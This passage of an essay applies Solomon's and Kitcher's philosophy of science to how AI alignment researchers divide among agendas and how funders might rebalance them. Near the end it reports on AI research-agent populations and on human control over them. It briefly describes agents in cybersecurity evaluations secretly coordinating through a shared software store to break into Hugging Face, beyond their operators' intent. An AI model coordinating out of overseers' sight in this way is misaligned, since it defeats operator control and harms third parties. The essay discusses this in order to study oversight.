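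An altruist also can't use a ranking of agendas by promise alone to find where they would add the most. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security and ranked them by importance multiplied by tractability. This score doesn't account for how many people already work in each area, so the highest-ranked area may be so crowded that a newcomer would add more in the one ranked twentieth. If everyone followed the ranking, they would make the same mistake as the chemists who all used X-rays.

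The wish to do neglected work better explains the early history of the field. Most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. The few people who worked on it then could expect little credit outside their own circle. They may have been altruists, or convinced by Yudkowsky's writings, or both. People who join now give up much less, and even someone who cares only about her career would have good reasons to join. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and MATS is almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

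### A tally for two agendas

The table attempts Solomon's equal-weight tally for sparse coding, which is experimental, and the learning-theoretic agenda, which is theoretical.

| Influence | Class | Sparse coding | Learning-theoretic agenda | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking results that people can inspect | Empirical | +1 | 0 | Published work; its effect on choices is inferred |
| Poor results on practical tasks | Empirical | −1 | 0 | DeepMind's change of priorities |
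| Money | Non-empirical | +1 | +1 | Arb Research's lists of funders |
| Approval of company leaders | Non-empirical | +1 | 0 | Anecdotal: one critic, speaking of interpretability generally |
| Supply of students and advisors | Non-empirical | +1 | 0 | Anecdotal: Saphra and Wiegreffe |
| Papers that are easy to publish | Non-empirical (credit) | +1 | 0 | An argument from academic incentives |
| Complaints about rediscovered methods | Non-empirical | −1 | 0 | Anecdotal: language researchers |
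| Appeal of mathematical proof | Non-empirical | 0 | +1 | Inferred from the agenda's aims |
| Long mathematical preparation | Non-empirical | 0 | −1 | Inferred |
| **Empirical total** | | **0** | **0** | |
| **Non-empirical total** | | **3** | **1** | |

The non-empirical totals for sparse coding and the learning-theoretic agenda differ by two points, a gap Solomon accepted as close enough in evolutionary biology. Yet sparse coding has roughly 25 times as many researchers. Weighting every factor equally hides much of the reason. Both agendas get one point for funding, although Arb Research describes the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly", while the learning-theoretic agenda has four, including Coefficient Giving and the British government's AI Security Institute. The empirical totals are no more informative, because an agenda with a success and a failure gets the same score as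 one with neither.

Small changes to the list also alter the result. If the same few companies and funders account for the money, the leaders' approval and the supply of students, those three influences on sparse coding should count as one, and the non-empirical totals become 1 and 1. If the complaints about rediscovery discouraged nobody, the totals are 4 and 1. The tally is therefore inconclusive, and a better argument that sparse coding has had unfair support would start from the money itself.

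It is also unclear which agendas have had any empirical success. Supporters of sparse coding can point to components inside language models that seem to correspond to recognizable ideas, and to experiments that used these components to change a model's behavior. Critics have replied that the method finds equally readable components in untrained networks with random settings, and that two runs of the method on the same data can find different components. If so, naming a component is not enough to show that we have explained how the trained network works.

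Iterative alignment has a stronger claim to success, since it makes the chatbots people now use more helpful and less harmful, which is success at controlling what happens. But its critics mainly worry about future systems that might deceive the people training them, and they deny that good behavior in today's models is evidence about those systems. Arb Research's summary of the case for iterative alignment includes the assumption that such deception is hard. The two sides can therefore agree on the results of every experiment so far and still disagree about whether the agenda has succeeded at the problem that matters.

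The overlap between agendas makes it hard to say how many there are. Arb Research divides interpretability into 14 lines of work but admits that the division isn't very clean, and some papers and many researchers appear under more than one. If all 14 and one theoretical agenda have had some success, Solomon's standard would give theory one fifteenth of the non-empirical influences. If interpretability counts as one agenda, theory should have half. A similar choice about how to count reversed the verdict on evolutionary biology.

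The most serious difficulty for theorists is Solomon's rule that nobody should work on a theory with no empirical success. The learning-theoretic agenda has produced theorems, including guarantees about how well a learner can do in a world that the learner's assumptions don't fully describe. But a theorem can be correct without predicting, explaining or controlling anything that has happened, so on a strict reading of the rule, nobody should work on the agenda.

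Natural abstractions may meet Solomon's rule by explaining something already known. Its supporters expect different minds to form many of the same concepts, and some research suggests that separately trained networks represent the world in similar ways. If the theory explains this, it has an empirical success of its own. The learning-theoretic agenda is in a worse position because it is mainly about what future systems should be like. A funder who thinks those systems will be dangerous could reasonably reject the rule here, since waiting for empirical success may mean waiting until the systems exist.

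### How much do experts agree about promise?

Kitcher's approach would let a funder support an agenda with good prospects and no record. But it assumes that everyone agrees on the prospects, and alignment researchers do not. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for experiments in response to 45 questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

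Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal of a pair 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, at 68 percent. It was 64 percent for confident judgments about proposals that answered different questions, which is closer to a choice between agendas.

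To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that researchers agree on these pairs 77 percent of the time, or 83 percent on the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison. Because these are the easy cases, 53 percent is a better guide to how often researchers agree on an ordinary choice between two plausible projects.

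They also classified the causes of disagreement from recordings of the discussions. In 23 percent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they gave different weights to a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. Kuhn described differences of this kind. Another 28 percent of cases came from misreading a proposal, unclear text, or doubt about whether the proposal had to answer the question, and 9 percent came from not knowing about earlier work.

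The misunderstandings don't give a community useful diversity, because a researcher who misreads a proposal today might read it correctly next week. Different expectations about how AI systems will behave could keep researchers on different agendas for years. If each researcher worked on what she thought most promising, those expectations would spread people over several agendas without a prize or altruism.

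The study gives only limited support to that explanation. All the proposals were for experimental work, and all the researchers came from two organizations, so the study did not compare experimenters with theorists. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, which may be too little time to form a considered opinion. People think much longer before committing years to an agenda, and they talk to mentors and colleagues who may already agree with one another. Their considered views could be more or less uniform than these scores.

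The low agreement is also compatible with AE Studio's finding that researchers can predict the community's opinion. Researchers can disagree a great deal about particular projects and still all know which broad directions are popular. This would suit a credit seeker, for whom knowing what colleagues will admire matters more than knowing what is true. It would also allow a popular agenda to keep growing even if few researchers agreed on which of its projects were good.

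Disagreement about prospects did little harm in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, but the average opinion in the simulation was correct. Nobody knows whether that is true in alignment. If nearly everyone has learned from the same forums and mentors, they may err in the same direction, and averaging their opinions will not remove the error.

### Which explanation fits best

Solomon's general claim fits alignment researchers well, since many different influences act on them and most people who work on an agenda seem to believe in it. Her tally adds little, because the result depends so much on how one counts agendas and what one accepts as a success. The evidence for bias is strongest for entry into the field and early training, where researchers, critics and outside observers all describe the same forums, programs and social ties. It is much weaker for particular agendas. For example, the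 claim that Anthropic's leaders made interpretability popular comes from someone who opposes interpretability work.

The pursuit of credit probably explains part of why researchers concentrate on work that leads quickly to papers and jobs. In Kitcher's version, people leave a crowded method for a better chance at a single prize. This fits less well, because newcomers kept joining crowded agendas. It fits better to suppose that people seeking credit join a crowd because it offers readers, citations and employers, but peer pressure would lead to much the same behavior. Altruism plausibly led people to enter the field when it was obscure, and some still cite it, but their behavior since then has not shown whether it determines what they work on.

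The evidence supports moderate confidence that no single motive explains how researchers are divided among agendas, and low confidence in any ranking of the motives. Most of the testimony comes from a few people who spoke to one journalist, and the surveys collected opinions rather than accounts of past decisions. The headcounts date from 2025 and may already be out of date, because the field was growing so fast.

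## Changing the spread of research, and who should do it

Funders have to decide what to pay for next even when they can't tell which motives led scientists to different approaches. Solomon suggests measures that don't require any scientist to reason better: creating grants and prizes for a neglected approach, using conferences and visual aids to expose scientists to its results, and increasing its ideological appeal.

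Grants and prizes offer money and credit, so Solomon would use the motive of Kitcher's prize seekers to correct a spread that other influences have distorted. Conferences make a theory more salient, as the roadshows did for continental drift. Her article doesn't explain how to increase a theory's ideological appeal, but early genetics suggests a way. Some biologists liked Mendelism because a ruling nucleus resembled the social order they believed in, and supporters of its rivals could have attracted others by presenting the cell as a partnership. Increasing ideological appeal is the riskiest of her suggestions, because people who choose a theory for its politics may keep it after the evidence no longer supports it.

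### How exact does the spread have to be?

Solomon's 2001 standard requires equal non-empirical influences on every successful theory, which seems to mean that a funder must get the balance exactly right. *Norms of Epistemic Diversity*, her 2006 paper that uses rival theories of smell as its main example, is less strict. In it she rejects both leaving diversity to take care of itself and prescribing it in detail. She considers diversity a blunt tool and thinks a community usually has several adequate ways to spread its researchers.

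Kitcher's model supports her. If the two methods' chances of success can rise no higher than 0.8 and 0.1, the community's chance of success is 0.896 at the best split, 60 to 40, and only slightly lower at 50 to 50 (0.894) and 80 to 20 (0.886). It falls to 0.826 at 97 to 3. A funder who recognizes a very lopsided split and moves it some way towards the middle will therefore get most of the benefit without knowing the best split.

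### Separate judgments or a shared verdict

Someone also has to judge which neglected approaches deserve money. Funders often ask a panel to discuss proposals until it agrees, but Solomon's other 2006 paper, *Groupthink versus The Wisdom of Crowds*, gives reasons to avoid this. People under pressure to agree may keep quiet about evidence that doesn't fit. Combining people's separate judgments can produce better decisions than a group discussion or a single expert. Solomon values dissent because dissenters often have data or insights that a group loses while reaching consensus, whereas John Stuart Mill valued it for the discussion it provokes.

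The statistical case for separate judgments depends on how closely the judges' errors are related. If each of n reviewers is typically wrong by s points, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r, their average is typically wrong by

s√(r + (1 − r)/n)

If ten reviewers are each wrong by 20 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is wrong by only 6.3 points. If discussion or a shared education raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, the average is wrong by 14.8 points. With a thousand such reviewers, it would still be wrong by 14.1 points.

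*Collective Intelligence* calls averaging a poor substitute for deliberation except in limited circumstances. In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) modelled group voting mathematically and found that discussion beforehand usually helps, with four systematic exceptions. Without discussion, voters count widely shared evidence too many times, give the best-informed person no extra weight, and miss conclusions that follow only from combining what different people know. This is awkward for Solomon, because if a dissenter is valuable for what she knows, the other reviewers need to hear it before they vote. On a panel of ten that never met, a geologist who knew the southern rocks would have had only a tenth of the influence.

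An experiment with a large crowd suggests a compromise. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes how people first guessed the answers to factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then discussed four of the questions in groups of five, spending a minute on each. Downes reports in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* that the average of the answers such groups agree on can be more accurate than the average of the whole crowd. Answering questions with known answers is very different from judging rival theories, but a funder could copy the method by asking several small panels to discuss the same proposals separately.

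How the funder combines reviewers' judgments matters just as much. If seven of ten reviewers prefer one theory and the funder follows the majority on every grant, that theory gets all the money. If each reviewer instead controls a tenth of the budget, the other theory can get up to 30 percent, so the funder can support work on both theories without choosing between them.

Doctors do need a consensus, because they have to treat patients while the research continues. According to *Commentary from Miriam Solomon*, by 2015 she had come to appreciate the importance of consensus in medicine and of the conferences that medical bodies hold to reach it.

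### Rolin and Wray's objections

Rolin and Wray think that Solomon asks too little of scientists and too much of policy makers. They object that a few useful biases don't justify leaving individuals unconstrained. Her best reply is that a bias's value depends on what influences other scientists. Du Toit's attachment to southern rocks was useful because few geologists shared it, so nobody could have discovered its usefulness by examining him alone.

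That is a good reason not to forbid attachment to one's own data, but it doesn't justify having no rules, since a scientist who fakes results to become famous does harm whatever influences other scientists. Solomon says she doesn't endorse sloppy thinking and denies only that clear thinking is enough, so she could accept a rule against fraud. But Rolin and Wray are right that her argument doesn't show that working on a successful theory is the only constraint individuals need.

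Rolin and Wray propose a duty to answer challenges because rival groups who never have to answer each other may stagnate, and because a challenge gives scientists a reason to look for new evidence. Scientists who can't defend a preference should consider which other theories could explain the same successes. They also deny that a community can be responsible if none of its members is. They discuss the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's example of a crew bringing a ship into harbor. Nobody on board knows everything the crew knows, but each member can justify his own part of the work.

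Solomon's account of plate tectonics seems to contradict this, because she says the community chose the theory for its successes throughout geology although no individual did. But a specialist in magnetism could have defended the theory with magnetic data and a seismologist with earthquake records, much like members of the crew. The two views differ over the late converts who simply followed their colleagues. Solomon can approve of their conversion because the theory's successes justified it, whereas Rolin and Wray would want them to be able to give reasons.

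Ritola, in *Deliberative Democracy, the Deliberating Agent, and Critical Thinking*, also defends a duty to answer challenges. He accepts that groups can amplify errors and give agreement too much weight, but thinks the duty is still important when people make decisions that bind others. His subject is democratic politics, so his argument applies more directly to an official spending public money than to a chemist choosing a method.

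The duty to answer challenges falls more heavily on scientists in the minority. Suppose a field is split 97 to 3, and each person sends one challenge a year to someone on the other side. Each member of the minority would get about 32 challenges a year, while each member of the majority would get about one every 32 years. If a funder wants critics to get answers, it may have to pay for the minority's time.

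Rolin and Wray object that policy makers can't see most non-empirical influences and so can't balance them. They suggest using visible substitutes, such as scientists' gender or ethnic background, which may sometimes indicate different perspectives but don't guarantee them.

This objection is strong against Solomon's 2001 standard, which requires equal totals, and weaker against her practical proposals. Administrators can see some of the largest influences because they create them. For example, there were records of the money breeders gave American Mendelians and the posts universities created for them. An official who knows only about grants, posts and equipment can't confirm that the influences are equal, but can notice when nearly all the visible ones favor one side.

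Rolin and Wray add that officials are likely to be as unreliable as scientists. Solomon's proposals don't require officials to reason better than scientists, because officials can change the incentives of a whole field, which individual scientists can't. But this also makes their mistakes more harmful, since a biased funder may misdirect a hundred careers, while a biased scientist misdirects one. The obvious protection is to have several funders who decide independently. Because Solomon rejects the invisible hand, she can't assume that the funders' biases will differ, so somebody would still have to check whether they do.

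Finally, Rolin and Wray argue that a funder doesn't need social empiricism, because "plain old fashioned empiricism" already recommends supporting any theory that has some empirical success. Taken literally, this advice can leave a bad spread almost unchanged. Suppose two theories are equally successful, but one has 97 researchers and the other has 3. If a funder divides ten new posts equally between them, they will have 102 and 8 researchers; if the funder gives all ten to the smaller group, they will have 97 and 13.

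Rolin and Wray could correctly reply that the funder can see the unequal numbers without knowing what caused them. A theory's successes and the number of scientists working on it are usually enough to show whether it needs more people, but not how to recruit them. If scientists avoid the theory because nobody taught them its methods, a prize may attract no one. Solomon's list of influences is therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether a field needs one.

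### A field split 97 to 3

Suppose a funder can pay for ten posts in this field. Theory A has 97 researchers and theory B has three, and each explains something the other can't. Suppose also that A has at most a 0.8 chance of solving the field's main problem and B at most 0.1, and that these chances rise with the number of researchers as in Kitcher's first model. Adding ten people to A would then raise the field's chance of success by 0.003 percentage points, while adding them to B would raise it by 4.7 points.

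The most direct measure is to hire ten people for B. It can fall short if the three people already there leave. If they care only about credit, they would have a reason to go, since each would have a 0.56 percent chance of credit as one of 13 researchers on B and a 0.82 percent chance after moving to A. B would then have ten people, and the gain would be 3.7 points instead of 4.7. The funder would notice this only by counting everyone who works on B, because the number of grants would match the plan. Applicants may also rename their old work to qualify for the money. Their new papers would then use the same methods and cite the same literature as before.

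A grant can also fail because it is too small. If B needs twenty people to reach its maximum chance of success, as in Kitcher's model of critical mass, three people have about 6 percent of the chance that twenty would have, six have 22 percent, and thirteen have 72 percent. An underfunded group may produce nothing for years and look the same as a group working on a bad theory. The funder should therefore ask what instruments and staff the work needs before setting a deadline for results.

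*The devil is in the (historical) details* raises a different danger, that the minority exists mainly to create doubt. The warning sign would be a group that publishes criticisms of A but adds nothing to what B can explain.

Changing the reward rules costs less at first, since a funder pays a prize only after somebody succeeds. To change the split, the prize must reward only success with B. If prize seekers respond as Kitcher supposes, the field would split 80 on A and 20 on B when success with B is worth 2.3 times as much as success with A, and 60 and 40 when it is worth 5.4 times as much. Overshooting would do little harm, since even a prize that made success with B worth eight times as much would produce an even split.

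The main risk is that nobody responds. Researchers trained in A may be unable to do the work, or to go without income while they try. The funder would then see hardly any new names among those working on B, and the prize might eventually go to one of the original three. A narrowly defined prize can also attract people who meet its terms and then leave, so it matters whether anyone builds on the winning result.

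Recruiting from other disciplines makes the most sense if training caused the imbalance, because newcomers haven't learned to think in A's terms. But they will need mentors and jobs, and nearly all of these are with A. If the newcomers also split about 97 to 3 after a few years, recruitment has enlarged the field without changing its spread. They may also stay with B and find that no one outside B reads their work, as research on the pivot penalty suggests. In that case, almost all the citations to their papers will come from others working on B.

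Grants are the best first choice when the cause is unknown, because they can also help reveal it. If more qualified people apply than the funder can support, it can pick among them by lottery and later compare the winners with the losers. If the winners work on B and the losers go back to A, money was probably the obstacle. If the losers work on B anyway, they didn't need the grant. If hardly anyone qualified applies, the obstacle is more likely to be training or belief, and recruitment or conferences are worth trying next. The funder can stop supporting work on B once A explains everything that B does.

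### Populations of AI researchers

The designers of AI research agents can try to set how cautious or loyal each agent will be, which nobody can do for human scientists. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a running system of about ten thousand AI agents. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, which keep their identities and records from one project to the next and compete for computing time. Designers give each one a tolerance for risk and a role. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend work that already shows results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings.

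In Solomon's terms, such a role is a non-empirical decision vector, and the designers can set its proportions directly. They can also decide how much credit matters by choosing whether reviewers see a principal investigator's reputation. A human, called the mayor, writes the calls for proposals, chooses which laboratories receive them, defines the reviewers and sets the total computing budget, but assigns no tasks. Three AI judges score each proposal separately for its method, value and boldness, so the system combines judgments without discussion, as Solomon recommended in 2006.

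Asaria and colleagues argue that a large population of agents will organize itself if nobody else organizes it. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared software store into a message board. They used it to divide up the work of breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, which their operators had not intended. The agents divided the work efficiently, but for a bad purpose.

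Research City's first results show how easily such a population can converge. The mayor asked for better ways to pretrain language models, that is, to train them on large amounts of text before any fine-tuning. The work soon concentrated on one idea, growing a large model from a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported the same quality with about 30 percent less computing, but not all the others that tested the idea agreed. The mayor based each later call on the laboratories' papers, so the calls narrowed along with the research. When a call named no direction, some laboratories proposed unrelated topics.

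Asaria and colleagues can't yet say whether the mavericks helped, because they haven't repeated the same calls with a different mix of roles. They could do this, whereas a human funder can't rerun a decade with more risk-takers. They also plan to rescore the same proposals with a milder boldness judge, since the original scored proposals about twelve points lower out of 100 than the other two judges did. This would show whether bold ideas were scarce or the judge was too harsh.

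Giving agents different roles may produce less variety than it seems to. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) distinguish differences among agents that come from randomness in their output, from instructions to take a certain perspective, and from different training data or designs. They expect some benefit from telling one copy of a model to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. But they also point out that a model criticizing its own work will generally have the same gaps in its knowledge as when it did the work. A maverick and a skeptic running on one model could therefore disagree about many things and still share a mistaken assumption that no designer wrote or noticed. Rolin and Wray's objection about influences that nobody can see applies to these assumptions too.

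Singer and Garzino Demo propose combining different kinds of models and rewarding agents for diverging from one another, much as successful contrarians in science get extra credit. They base their argument on the history of science and on research on human and simulated groups, and do not test teams of AI agents.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents as researchers on ten faults in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Five agents, all running on the model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault at the same time and shared their results. They could train a model for about 30 minutes in each attempt, and a separate program scored their work.

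To measure variety, Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into families and calculated Shannon entropy, which is zero if every method belongs to the same family. With two families, an even split scores 1 bit and a split of 98 to 2 scores 0.14. Across the ten faults, more variety was not associated with better performance, and variety stayed level or fell slightly as the scores rose. For the fault of giving in to users, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own better answers. On two other faults, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it proved more effective.

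Attempts to add variety had mixed results. Starting each of the five agents from a different human researcher's ideas did not help. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. These methods did at least as well on the main scores. In a separate test based on simulated conversations, the novel method was much better at reducing a model's tendency to seek power but worse at stopping it from giving in to users. Cutting the agents off from one another's results lowered their score from 23.3 to 17.1 percent of the possible improvement, though each condition was run only once.

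These findings fit the simulations in which limited communication helped only on very hard problems. An agent that gets a clear score within hours can discover that its method is poor and change it, so a group of such agents has little need for stubborn members. Choosing between alignment agendas is different, because researchers disagree about what would count as success. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that existing tests can measure. Since all five agents ran on one model, the study doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

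If a population like Research City were asked to improve its own institutions, its agents could rewrite the calls, the invitations and the instructions to reviewers. Asaria and colleagues therefore regard the computing budget, which the agents can't change, as the natural point of human control. A budget limits how much research the agents do, but not how they divide it among ideas. To stop them all from pursuing one idea, a human would also have to keep control of the calls and the reviewing.
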